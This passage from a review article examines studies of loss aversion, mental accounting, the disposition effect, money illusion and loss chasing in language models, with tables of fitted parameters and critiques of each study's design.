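| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | 16 | 0.23 | Yes |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.00 | 12 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | 13 | 0.23 | Yes |

λ may not be meaningful even when the fit is reliable. The values 0.01 and 4.00 recur throughout the results and appear to be the lowest and highest that the fitting procedure allowed. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-5-Mini pass both tests with a λ at one of these limits. GPT-5-Mini's λ of 4.00 probably means that it strongly favoured the safer lotteries and that the search stopped at its upper limit.

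The design makes such results likely, because only seven of the 35 pairs include losses. With a straight value curve and equal weights, a chooser who maximises expected value takes the safer lottery in one of the seven pairs and the riskier one in the other six. Anyone with a λ between about 0.3 and 1.5 would choose the same way, so the seven answers alone cannot be used to distinguish a loss-neutral model from a moderately loss-averse one. Always taking the riskier lottery implies a λ below 0.3, and always taking the safer one implies a λ above 9. The choice formula also has no consistency parameter, so randomness in the choices affects the estimates of λ and the curvature.

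Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models follow prospect theory more closely, and they recommend models with at least 14 billion parameters for work that relies on it. But the 14-billion-parameter model they tested failed both tests, while two 7-billion-parameter models passed. The difference between the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the smaller ones suggests that size may matter, but seven models are too few to establish a trend.

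They then replaced percentages with phrases such as "highly likely". To match phrases to percentages, they first had each model choose between a chance of $100 given as a percentage and one given in words, and recorded the percentage at which it was indifferent. In the first round of the main test, they reworded only the lotteries without losses and left the seven mixed pairs alone. This should hardly have changed λ, but it fell from 0.57 to 0.01 for Mistral 7B and rose from 0.01 to 4.00 for Qwen2.5 7B. The rise is less meaningful than it looks, because the confidence interval for Qwen2.5 7B ran from 0.01 to 4.00 and its R² was zero. The fit estimates all the parameters together, so changed answers to the gain lotteries can also change λ. The prompts also included some of the model's earlier answers, so the rewording may have affected its choices in the mixed pairs.

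Qwen2.5 32B was steadier, though its λ still ranged from 0.95 to 2.01. Its λ was lowest when the phrases described the safer lottery throughout and highest when they described only the riskier one. A model that dislikes vague odds would produce this pattern by avoiding whichever lottery had them. Mistral 7B's λ moved the same way, but Qwen2.5 14B's did not. A dislike of vague odds could also explain some strange results from the matching stage, where Qwen2.5 7B valued a "likely" win less than a 5% chance. *Sparks of Rationality* reports a very strong preference for known odds over unknown ones in most of the models it covers. If this explanation is right, part of the instability in λ comes from the vague odds and has little to do with losses.

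### How outcomes feel and what models choose

Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg made a broader comparison in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They tested nine post-trained models in June 2026 and used results for one base model from an earlier run. Each model rated how gains and losses would feel and chose between gambles and sure amounts. They simulated 30 participants per model, each a separate series of requests with its own selection of stakes. The ratings are only self-reports, and Marks and Vollberg do not take them as evidence that the models feel anything.

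In the rating task, the model was about to pick one of two shapes, with a 50% chance of winning or losing a stated amount between £0.20 and £12. It rated how that outcome would feel from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Marks and Vollberg collected the ratings in three ways:

- **Single:** each outcome had its own prompt, and the model saw nothing else.
- **Memory:** the model still rated one outcome at a time, but the prompt also contained its earlier questions and answers.
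- **Joint:** the model rated all 40 outcomes in one list.

All nine post-trained models gave single ratings. Only GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 did all three versions.

Marks and Vollberg fitted the curve rating = β × amount^ρ to the ratings, separately for gains and losses. β is the strength of the rating at £1, and ρ shows how quickly it grows with the amount, with ρ = 1 meaning a straight line. In the single version, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37, so the ratings grew much more slowly than the amounts. On the fitted curve for Kimi K2.5, a £1 gain has a rating of about 18 and a £10 gain about 29.

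Gains also produced stronger ratings than equal losses. Kimi K2.5 rated a £10 loss at about −23. β was higher for gains in eight of the nine models, by 1.2 points (GPT-5.2) to 24.3 points (Gemini 3 Flash). Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but equal losses only about halfway down. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more strongly than gains below about £2 and gains more strongly above that. The models' pattern is the reverse of loss aversion. It also differs from typical human ratings, since people who did a similar task rated gains and losses about equally.

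The limits of the scale may explain some of the flattening, because a model that gives £1 a high rating has little room left to rate £12 higher. Marks and Vollberg did not test a wider scale. However, a symmetrical scale would not by itself favour gains.

The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, showed the same asymmetry, with average fitted ratings of +41 for a £5 gain and −32 for a £5 loss. This suggests post-training is not the only source of the pattern. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model in February 2026 and an older prompt that did not mention the 50% chance.

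When the two models rated all the outcomes together, the curves became almost straight, with ρ between 0.87 and 0.98. The advantage for gains disappeared for GPT-5-nano and reversed slightly for Kimi K2.5. Most of GPT-5-nano's simulated participants copied the amounts, rating a £12 gain as +12 and a £12 loss as −12. Copying is an easy way to fill in a long list, so this result may reflect the format as much as any comparison between outcomes. The memory version is better evidence because the model still gave one rating at a time, and ρ rose to between 0.34 and 0.56. In a second experiment, about percentage changes in share prices, the curves also became straighter from single to memory to joint ratings.

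The choices looked quite different from the single ratings. The table shows how often each model took the gamble when its expected value was higher than, lower than or equal to that of the sure option. These shares cover all the gambles, but λ comes only from the mixed ones. The last column gives the prize, calculated from the fitted curves, at which the model would be indifferent to a gamble with an even chance of winning it or losing £10.

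| Model | Gamble better | Gamble worse | Equal | λ | Prize needed to risk £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14% | 1.03 | £10.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% | 1.08 | £10.40 |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% | 1.08 | £10.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% | 1.04 | £11.20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 10% | 38% | 1.05 | £11.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% | 1.19 | £10.50 |
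| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 54% | 57% | 0.88 | £4.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 21% | 23% | 1.03 | £11.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32% | 23% | 11% | 1.59 | £14.00 |

The highest λ, 1.59 for Llama 4 Maverick, is also the least reliable. The model refused most gambles whether they were good or bad, and prospect theory predicted its choices worse than a constant acceptance rate would have, so its λ mostly reflects a general tendency to refuse. GPT-4o-mini tended to accept gambles, including more than half of those that were worse than the sure option, which helps explain its λ of 0.88.

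Ranking models by λ is misleading, even among the better-behaved ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a higher λ than Gemini 3 Flash but accepts a £10 risk for a smaller prize. This is because λ compares the weights of a £1 loss and a £1 gain, while the choice at £10 also depends on how the value curves for gains and losses bend. Gemini 3 Flash's value curve is very flat, so only a much larger prize makes up for a slightly heavier loss.

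Most of the models took the sure option when the expected values were equal, and this alone can push λ above 1, as it did with the $6 tie. In three of the six runs of the share-price experiment, the model bought whenever the expected change was positive and never when it was zero or negative. The fit returned a λ of 1.106 for each of these three, but any value slightly above 1 would reproduce the same choices. Marks and Vollberg rightly decline to interpret the estimate.

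Showing a model many gambles at once can also change the result. For Kimi K2.5, the λ fitted to all its choices about money was 1.07 when each gamble had its own prompt, 1.18 when earlier trials were visible, and 1.28 when all the gambles appeared together. For GPT-5-nano, λ stayed between 1.005 and 1.04. Most of the mixed gambles offered more to win than to lose, and such uneven ranges can make people appear loss averse. They might have had the same effect on Kimi K2.5, but this experiment did not vary the ranges.

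Marks and Vollberg also tested whether a model's own ratings predicted its choices better than the amounts of money did. The ratings did so only for Kimi K2.5 with its earlier ratings in view, and even then a prospect-theory model fitted separately to each simulated participant did better. The asymmetry weakened or reversed in most of the ratings that allowed comparison, and a choice always presents two options together, unlike a single rating. The results therefore do not justify concluding that the models favour gains and suppress this when they choose.

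The clearest change from the models of 2022 to 2024 is that newer models are more competent. Ross and colleagues had to discard seven of their nine models for incoherent answers. In 2026, five of the nine models in the table took at least 94% of the gambles that were better than the sure option and at most 10% of those that were worse. Newer models did not always do better, since Llama 4 Maverick followed expected value much less closely than the older Llama 3.1 70B.

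### What a fitted λ says about a model

If λ measured a general attitude to losses, it should also predict behaviour in tasks without gambles. The endowment effect, people's reluctance to sell what they own, offers a test because economists often attribute it to loss aversion. A model with a λ of 1 should give about the same price as a buyer and as a seller. In *Sparks of Rationality*, however, all the models gave lower prices as sellers than as buyers. Qwen3 4B, which showed almost no loss aversion in coin flips, gave an average selling price of $5.17 and an average buying price of $7.89 for small items such as mugs and notebooks.

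One possible reason is that "selling" suggests wanting to get rid of something. The researchers tested this by telling Qwen3 that the item was an unexpected gift and that someone else wanted to buy it. The average selling price was $4.13, compared with $3.84 when the owner wanted to get rid of the item, and both were far below the buying price. The researchers suggest that the model may have been naming a fair price for the other person instead of protecting its own interests. λ from the coin flips did not predict the prices.

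A fitted loss-aversion coefficient (λ) is best read as a summary of one model's choices under one prompt and over one range of stakes. It can help predict the model's choices in similar gambles if prospect theory fits the data well, the model accepts some gambles and refuses others, and the estimate is not at the edge of the permitted range. It does not show that the model gives losses a special weight internally, or that its financial advice will be cautious. Anyone using λ to compare models should also report how often each one takes the sure option when the expected values are equal.

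On the best evidence so far, the models that follow expected value closely show little loss aversion. The top five in the table need a possible gain of between £10.10 and £11.20 to risk losing £10, and tie-breaking could account for much of the excess over £10. Whether this makes them less loss averse than people depends on which estimate for people is used. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, a person with the classic λ of 2.25 would need about £25, but a person with Yechiam and Zeif's estimate of 1.07 would need about £10.80, which is within the models' range.

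## Whether language models treat money as interchangeable

A fitted λ describes choices about single gambles. Mental accounting concerns an earlier step, deciding which outcomes belong together. If money is fungible, losing a ticket is as bad as losing a banknote of the same value, two wins of $50 are worth one win of $100, and the price someone paid for a share is irrelevant to whether they should sell it. People often break each of these rules. A model might follow one and break another, so each needs its own test.

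### Equal losses under different labels

Malberg and colleagues turned the theatre ticket problem into a business decision and gave it to 20 models, all in versions released in 2024. In one case, a manager has permanently lost an investment, and the model rates whether to make another like it. In the other, the manager has lost the same amount on something unrelated, and the model rates whether to make the investment as planned. Each model saw the two cases separately and could reason before answering on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o filled in the details for five tests in each of 200 management scenarios, so every model faced 1,000 pairs of cases.

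For most of the biases in the study, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. Ratings of 7 and 2 give a score of 5/7, or about 0.71. A model that treats the two losses alike scores zero.

Fourteen of the 20 models scored within 0.15 of zero. The five highest scorers were GPT-4o (0.74), Llama 3.1 70B (0.62), Gemma 2 27B (0.56), Yi-Large (0.36) and Claude 3 Haiku (0.34). Llama 3.2 1B scored −0.38, but it failed to choose an option in a third of its tests across all the biases. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because Llama 3.1 405B, a larger version of the second-highest scorer, scored 0.01. The mean of 0.14 is well below the five highest scores and overstates the effect in most of the other models.

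Even the high scores are hard to interpret. A replacement ticket gets you into the same play, but a failed investment may be a reason to expect the next one to fail too, so a manager who declines to repeat it could be learning from the failure. The scores would be easier to interpret if the first investment were always lost for a reason unrelated to its merits, such as theft.

### Gains and losses valued apart or together

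The value function predicts when people will prefer to keep outcomes apart. If someone values two gains of $50 separately, each one starts from zero, where the curve is steepest. In a single gain of $100, the second $50 falls on a flatter part of the curve. For any exponent α between 0 and 1 and any positive x and y:

x^α + y^α > (x + y)^α

With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, two separate gains of 50 are worth 2 × 50^0.88, about 62.5, and a single gain of 100 is worth 100^0.88, about 57.5. Losses follow the same curve downwards, so two separate losses hurt more than one loss of the same total. Hedonic framing is the idea that people arrange outcomes in whichever way feels better. The table uses the 1992 values for both α and λ.

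| Outcomes | Valued apart | Combined | Better for the chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $50 and win $50 | 62.5 | 57.5 | Apart |
| Lose $50 and lose $50 | −140.7 | −129.5 | Combined |
| Win $100 and lose $50 | −12.8 | 31.3 | Combined |
| Lose $100 and win $10 | −121.9 | −118.0 | Combined |

λ can change the ranking only when a gain and a loss occur together. Sellers sometimes present a small rebate separately from a large price, so that the buyer has something to enjoy. With λ at 2.25, this helps only if the rebate is tiny: against a loss of $1,000, a separate rebate feels better at $3 but not at $4. With λ at 1.3, it feels better up to about $280. What counts as human-like treatment of a mixed outcome therefore depends on the disputed size of human loss aversion.

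*Can LLMs Mimic Human-Like Mental Accounting and Behavioral Biases?* (Leng, July 2024) seems to be the first study devoted to mental accounting in language models. It compared results in English, Chinese, Spanish and French. The models had human-like value functions, including loss aversion, in Spanish and French but not in English or Chinese. They did not follow hedonic framing as people do, which Leng tentatively attributes to their being more sensitive to losses and less sensitive to gains.

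When the outcomes were spread over time, the models tended to separate losses as well as gains in Chinese, Spanish and French, but not in English. Leng writes that people, by contrast, typically separate only gains. But Thaler's 1999 review reported that people also preferred to have losses on separate occasions, contrary to the theory, perhaps because one loss makes the next one hurt more. The models' responses in those three languages may therefore be closer to people's than Leng suggests.

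Leng's conference abstract does not name the models tested or give effect sizes. The differences between languages may arise because a model learned different habits from text in each language, or because the translated problems differ in wording.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* did not test split gains, but its ratings allow a rough prediction for a newer model, Kimi K2.5. On the curve fitted to its ratings of amounts shown one at a time, a £5 gain scores about 25 and a £10 gain about 29, so two separate £5 gains would total about 50. The curve from its ratings of amounts shown together is nearly straight, so splitting a gain would make very little difference. Whether the model appears to prefer separate gains could therefore depend on whether the experimenter shows it the amounts together.

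Thaler also distinguished the value of having something from the pleasure of getting a good deal on it. He called this pleasure transaction utility. It depends on the difference between the price paid and the price the buyer considers normal. A $3 drink that normally costs $5 brings a gain of $2 on top of the value of the drink itself. Leng concludes that in all four languages the models responded to transaction utility much as people do, because they distinguished between consuming something when it was bought and consuming it later. This evidence is indirect, because a model could respond to the timing without responding to the bargain. A test that varied only the normal price would be more convincing.

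### Whether the purchase price decides when to sell

Investors who use the purchase price as their reference point see each share as a winner or a loser. Suppose an investor bought a share for $100, and its price is equally likely to rise or fall by $20 next. If it now trades at $120, selling locks in a $20 gain, which the investor values at 14.0, while holding gives an even chance of a $40 gain or nothing, valued at 12.8. If it trades at $80, selling locks in a $20 loss, valued at −31.4, while holding gives an even chance of a $40 loss or nothing, valued at −28.9. The investor therefore sells the winner and keeps the loser, a pattern called the disposition effect, although both shares have the same prospects. In mental accounting terms, which *Representation Without Control* (2026) sets out, an unsold share is an open account, and selling it closes the account and resets the reference point.

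Researchers measure the disposition effect with a ratio, the proportion of gains realized divided by the proportion of losses realized. An investor with no bias has a ratio of 1. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, by Brandon Yee and Krishna Sharma, uses a human benchmark of 1.6 and reports ratios between 0.01 and 0.21 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It treats these ratios as evidence that the models are less biased than people. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, give a fuller account of what appear to be the same experiments and describe the disposition effects as "near-zero". Both papers mention 24,000 pairs of simulated agents and scenarios, but Yee and Koh explain that this total includes a fifth model, which they excluded because its answers were hard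 to parse. The other four models account for 19,200 pairs.

A ratio near zero indicates a large bias in the opposite direction. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.06 means it sold losers about 17 times as readily as winners. Yee and Koh use 1.0 as the value for no bias in their own sample-size calculation.

Malberg and colleagues found the same reversal by a different method. Their models owned two assets, one of which had recently gained between 10% and 50% while the other had lost an amount in the same range, and had to say which they would rather sell. A second version swapped the winner and the loser, so a liking for one of the assets could not produce a bias. All 20 models scored below zero, 16 of them at −0.67 or lower, with a mean of −0.73. (The published mean is −0.69, apparently because it includes a baseline that answers at random.)

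These results are evidence against a human-like disposition effect in models from 2024 and 2025, but they do not show that the models ignore the past price. A model that did so would sell winners and losers equally often. There are at least two explanations that do not require it to care about the purchase price itself. When nothing else distinguishes two assets, "sell the loser" is a free way to break the tie, and even a slight preference applied every time gives an extreme ratio. The model may also expect recent trends to continue. Yee and Koh measured this in a separate forecasting task with the formula

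forecast return = average return + θ × (latest return − average return)

When θ is 0, the latest return has no effect on the forecast. The four models had θ values between 0.43 and 0.54, so they expected roughly half of an unusual return to carry over. An investor who expects this has a reason to sell a share that has just fallen.

Models also seem to set aside their preference for selling losers when the details give them a better reason to choose. Yee and Koh wrote ten scenarios in which the details should settle the decision. In one, the asset that is up 20% has just missed its earnings target by 40% and lost a major contract, while the asset that is down 10% is performing as expected. Pass rates ranged from 65% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 88% for GPT-4o-mini. These rates somewhat overstate the models' performance, since at least one scenario includes a tax rule that rewards selling the loser,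 and a model that always sells losers would pass it.

### What assigned profiles changed

Yee and Koh gave every simulated agent one of six investor profiles. Their baseline is the "rational" profile, an analytical investor who relies on expected values and updates beliefs by the rules of probability. The baseline figures therefore do not describe the models' unprompted behaviour, and some of the low bias may come from the instruction. Another profile described an investor who concentrates on protecting capital and finds losses particularly painful. The table compares each model's rational baseline with the highest value they obtained with biased profiles.

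| Model | λ, rational | λ, highest | Disposition ratio, rational | Disposition ratio, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.18 | 2.85 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.12 | 3.00 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 2.60 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.46 | 2.10 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Human benchmark used | 2.25 | | 1.60 | |

The profiles raised λ substantially and had similar effects on some other behaviours. GPT-4o-mini, for example, followed the crowd 90% of the time when given a profile that values collective wisdom, up from 58%. But no profile brought the disposition ratio anywhere near 1, let alone 1.6. Yee and Koh suggest that the models lack the emotional attachment that makes people hold on to losing investments.

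Prospect theory offers a simpler explanation. In the share example above, the model can only lose whether it sells the losing share or holds it, so a higher λ does not change the choice. To produce a disposition effect, a profile would have to make the model use the purchase price as its reference point and be willing to gamble to escape a loss. Telling the model to protect its capital probably does the opposite, since selling a falling share is an obvious way to prevent further losses.

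Yee and Koh report a correlation of 0.42 between λ and the disposition ratio, which they interpret as a sign that one parameter governs both. But they calculated it across all models and profiles together, so a profile could have shifted both measures without a shared parameter. Calculating the correlation separately for each profile would help settle this.

### Past prices in newer models

The tests described so far used models from 2024 and 2025 that developers have since replaced. A more recent study, *Money Illusion in Large Language Models* (Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione, 2025), tested for money illusion, the tendency to judge sums by the number of dollars instead of by what they can buy. It put problems from a 1997 study to the free chat versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered each question ten times, for 60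 answers per question. The table shows how often the models and the original participants gave the answer that fits the real value of the money.

| Question | Answer that fits real value | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cost to drink a $20 bottle of wine that now sells for $75? | $75 | 97% | 20% |
| Who made the better deal on the same book after inflation? | Joe | 23% | 13% |
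| Who is better off, someone with a 2% raise and no inflation or someone with a 5% raise and 4% inflation? | The 2% raise | 98% | 71% |
| Who did best on a house sale, after allowing for inflation or deflation? | The seller with a real gain | 98% | 37% |
| All prices and incomes have risen by 25%. Are you more or less likely to buy an armchair? | No change | 67% | 55% |
| In the same situation, are you more or less likely to sell a desk? | No change | 65% | 42% |

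Ciganovic and colleagues classify the wine and book problems as mental accounting, but the models performed very differently on the two. In economic terms, drinking the wine costs the $75 it would bring at auction, whatever its original price. Only a fifth of the human participants chose this answer. Another 30% felt that the bottle cost them nothing, and 25% felt that they had saved $55, as if the account for the wine had closed when they paid for it. The models gave the economic answer 58 times out of 60. The question asks about "your feeling of the cost", but the models had no wine to drink and may have answered it as a question about economics.

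In the book problem, Tom's store paid $20 a copy and Joe's store paid $22 a year later, after 10% inflation. Both have now sold 100 copies, Tom at $44 each and Joe at $45. The two purchase costs are the same in real terms, so Joe did better by a dollar a copy. But the nominal profit per copy is $24 for Tom and $23 for Joe, and 77% of the models' answers favoured Tom. Ciganovic and colleagues see this as the human preference for nominal over real profit. It could also reflect ordinary bookkeeping, which subtracts the invoice price from the sale price without adjusting for inflation. That would also let an old price affect a current judgement, but it would not be a psychological bias.

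The answers about the armchair and desk fit a reference point more closely. The price of each has risen from $400 to $500 along with everything else, so its real price has not changed. Even so, a third of the answers were that the model would be less likely to buy the armchair, and 30% were that it would be more likely to sell the desk. In both cases $400 serves as the normal price, which makes $500 a bad deal for a buyer and a good one for a seller. Transaction utility predicts this when the reference price has not kept up with inflation.

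The paper pools 60 answers from repeated trials of only six models, so the effective sample is smaller than 60. The 14 answers in favour of Joe could come mostly from one model that always chose him and another that sometimes did. Some answers cited the original study, so familiarity with it may have helped the models.

### Ownership and money already spent

To test for the endowment effect, Malberg and colleagues asked each model for the least it would accept to give up an asset and the most it would pay to acquire the same one. The average score was −0.05, and individual models ranged from −0.29 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.16 for Phi-3.5. These models showed no consistent endowment effect, whereas the reasoning models in *Sparks of Rationality* clearly reversed it. The two studies used different items and response scales, so the difference in results may have nothing to do with reasoning. Neither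 study supports the assumption that a model asked to price a user's belongings will overvalue them as the owner might.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (September 2026) tested for a sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each prompt asked the model whether to continue with a failing course of action, and either included or left out a sentence about the earlier investment. The prompts also varied in setting, persona and whether they named the effect, which made 12 combinations with 160 answers each. The sentence made no difference in nine of them and changed the result by less than two percentage points in the other three, compared with about 35 points in humans.

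The prompts may have made the right answer too easy by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. The model seems to have abandoned it almost every time, even when the prompt mentioned no earlier investment, so mentioning one could have had little visible effect. A choice between two nearly equal options would be a better test. Still, the result agrees with an earlier comparison of eight models, cited in the paper, that found negligible sunk cost effects.

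People may also persist with a failing decision because they made it themselves. Malberg and colleagues tested this by showing a model a past decision and evidence against it, and attributing the decision either to the model or to someone else. Scores ran from about zero to 0.17, so responsibility had little influence. However, the test did not vary how much money was at stake.

Agents that carry out long tasks offer a more realistic test, because they accumulate their own history. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reran an experiment in which people tend to stick with a goal after a better one becomes available. Each model completed it 40 times. The paper reports a match with human behaviour in one case, but the researchers could not rule out that the model had trained on the human data, which were public.

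*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026) covers newer systems, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5. To test for the sunk cost effect, the researchers gave agents a prepared record of unsuccessful searches and measured how often they then switched strategy. For comparison, they also used records of neutral documents, since a long history might discourage switching regardless of its contents. They detected no effect of the record's provenance in any model. The experiment involved wasted searches rather than money, though, and an agent that has spent part of a user's budget on a failing plan might behave differently.

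## Risk-taking after wins and losses

People bet differently after a win or a loss. One explanation, from mental accounting, is that they value the earlier result and the new bet together. For someone who cares only about final wealth, past results matter only because they leave more or less money, so a $30 win should hardly affect whether a person with $50,000 accepts a $9 coin flip.

### How earlier results change people's bets

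The house-money effect is the tendency to take more risk after a gain, because the winnings feel like the casino's money. The break-even effect is the tendency to be especially drawn, after a loss, to a bet that could win the whole loss back. *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (Thaler and Johnson, 1990) reported both effects in experiments with real money.

Thaler described three of their problems in his 1999 review. After winning $30, 70% of subjects accepted an even chance of winning or losing $9. After losing $30, only 40% accepted the same bet. The third problem also began with a $30 loss, but offered a choice between a sure $10 and a one-in-three chance of $30, which would recover the loss, and 60% gambled. The loss made people wary of gambling unless they had a chance to break even. The evidence for this break-even effect is now weaker, because an earlier loss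 did not make people seek risk in Li and Feldman's large replication.

Loss chasing means continuing to bet, or betting more, to win back earlier losses. Clinicians count it among the signs of pathological gambling. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* examined individual bets on horse races and found that bettors took more risk after gains, mostly with the money they had won, and less after losses. They still liked to break even, but did not necessarily choose riskier bets to do it.

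### Open and closed accounts

Studies disagreed for years about whether people take more or less risk after losses. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, argued that both findings are right. A loss is realized when money moves from one account to another, for example when a gambler pays up. Until then it is a paper loss. Imas found that people avoid risk after a realized loss and take more risk after a paper loss of the same size, a difference called the realization effect.

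Under the value function, the same loss can lead to opposite choices. Suppose someone has just won or lost $10 and can now take a coin flip that wins $13 or loses $10. The table uses the 1992 values for α and λ, with equal weights for heads and tails.

| Earlier result | Value of stopping | Value of the flip | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won or lost $10, account closed | 0 | −3.8 | Stop |
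| Lost $10, account open | −17.1 | −14.4 | Flip |
| Won $10, account open | 7.6 | 7.9 | Flip |

Closing the account resets the reference point to zero, so the person weighs a new $10 loss against a new $13 gain and refuses the flip. If the loss is still open, stopping leaves the person $10 down, while flipping leaves them either $3 up or $20 down. The flip is more appealing in this case because the second $10 of loss hurts less than the first. With an open gain, the worst outcome of the flip is zero, so loss aversion doesn't apply, which is the simplest form of the house-money effect.

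Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated Imas's main experiment with 203 people. Each could bet up to €2 on each of four throws of a die, with one number in six paying seven times the stake. After the third throw, the experimenters either paid out the earnings or left them open. Among people who had lost, the average final bet was 16 cents higher when the earnings were still open, but this difference was not statistically significant. Imas had found a difference of 38 cents. Among people who had won, the final bet was 22 cents higher when the earnings were still open, and this difference was significant. Winners whose earnings were still open almost never bet more than they had won, as the house-money effect implies.

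The effect disappeared in two further experiments (304 people in total) that did not use long shots. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, also found little difference between paper and realized results when the gambles offered a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss. One win on a long shot can recover several losses, which is often impossible with an even-money bet that has a low limit. The coin flip in the table makes the arithmetic easy, but it is not the kind of bet that has produced the effect in people.

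Flepp, Meier and Franck (2021), in *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking*, tested the realization effect in real casinos, where long shots are common. They used the records of individual slot machine players and treated each visit as an open account that closes when the player leaves. Their results supported the effect.

### Paper and settled losses in 25 models

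In *Representation Without Control* (May 2026), Ciarán Walsh and Emilio Barkett looked for the realization effect in the answers of 25 models, including QwQ-32B and GLM-5. They then ran two tests for it inside one small model.

The 25 models received short scenarios about a past gain or loss that was either still open or settled, with 11 combinations of outcome and status. Each model responded with a wager for the next session, between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs, and a rating from 1 to 5 of its appetite for slot machine risk. Of the 54,450 responses, 53,547 contained a usable wager.

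The wording clearly affected the answers, but the overall pattern differed from the one seen in people. Larger settled losses led to higher wagers, whereas people become more cautious after settling a loss. Large paper losses raised wagers, while small ones lowered them. Paper gains raised the risk rating, which fits a house-money effect, but lowered the wager, so a study that collected only wagers could have reported the opposite effect.

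Walsh and Barkett compared paper results with a paper result of zero, and settled results with a small settled loss. Their figures show how wagers change with the size of the result within each group, but not how wagers differ between a paper loss and a settled loss of the same size, which is Imas's effect. The rise in wagers after settled losses is still hard to reconcile with a closed account, because closing the account should make the size of the old loss irrelevant.

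The question about the "next session" also blurs the distinction between open and closed accounts. In the casino study, the end of a visit closes the account, so a careful reader might treat every earlier result as settled. The models only read about a loss, whereas people in the die experiments lost part of the real money they had received at the start.

### Six models at a slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), published for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, Lee, Shin and colleagues let models build up their own record of wins and losses. They use "addiction" only for behaviour that fits clinical criteria, such as chasing losses, and make no claim about whether models experience craving.

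Each game started with $100 of imaginary money. A bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so the average loss was 10% of the stake. The model could stop at any time. In one version every bet was $10, and in the other the model chose any amount from $5 to $100. Lee and colleagues combined five optional additions to the prompt in all 32 possible ways and ran each combination 50 times, which gave 1,600 games per model for each version.

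| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average chosen bet | Average rounds, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $23.50 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $10.80 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $17.60 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $23.80 | 7.7 |

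Some of the gap is mechanical, because losing $100 in $10 bets takes at least ten rounds, and models with fixed bets played only two to nine rounds on average. Llama and Claude went bankrupt slowly, over long games, but 320 of Gemini's 769 bankruptcies came on the first bet, when there was no earlier loss to chase.

Missing information about the odds explains only part of the result. The basic prompt did not mention the chance of winning or the payout, so a model had some reason to play a few rounds to find out. But a quarter of the prompts stated both, and when the models could choose their bets, Llama still went bankrupt in 79% of those games and Claude in 32%. In a separate experiment with bets of up to $70, Lee and colleagues told the models that the game lost money on average and that it was best to stop immediately. Bankruptcy with chosen bets fell from 82% to 47% for Llama, from 32%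 to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to zero for Gemma, which suggests that these models needed to be told what the odds implied as well as the odds themselves.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of choosing bets from the effect of bet size by giving both versions the same maximum bet of $10, $30, $50 or $70. The fixed version always staked the maximum. Averaged over GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini, the bankruptcy rate was still 7 to 45 percentage points higher when the model chose its bets. At the $70 maximum, Gemini staked an average of $64.50 per round with fixed bets and went bankrupt in 20% of games. When it chose its bets, it staked an average of only $47.90 per round, but it played twice as many rounds and went bankrupt in 62% of games.

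This comparison used a prompt with all five additions. With the basic prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule, so the freedom to choose did not by itself cause bankruptcy.

### The freedom to change a bet

Lee and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to separate the kinds of freedom a model has when it chooses its bets. They ran 100 games under each rule, or 200 when the model picked its bet only once.

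| Rule | Bankrupt | Average bet | Average rounds | Bet again after first loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet set at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Model picks once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 1.9 | 45% |
| Model picks every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 15.9 | 100% |
| Model picks every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 15.1 | 100% |

Letting the model choose its bet once or raising the limit had little effect on how often it went bankrupt. Bankruptcies rose sharply when the model could change its bet after seeing the result. Lee and colleagues conclude that this freedom matters because it lets the model chase losses.

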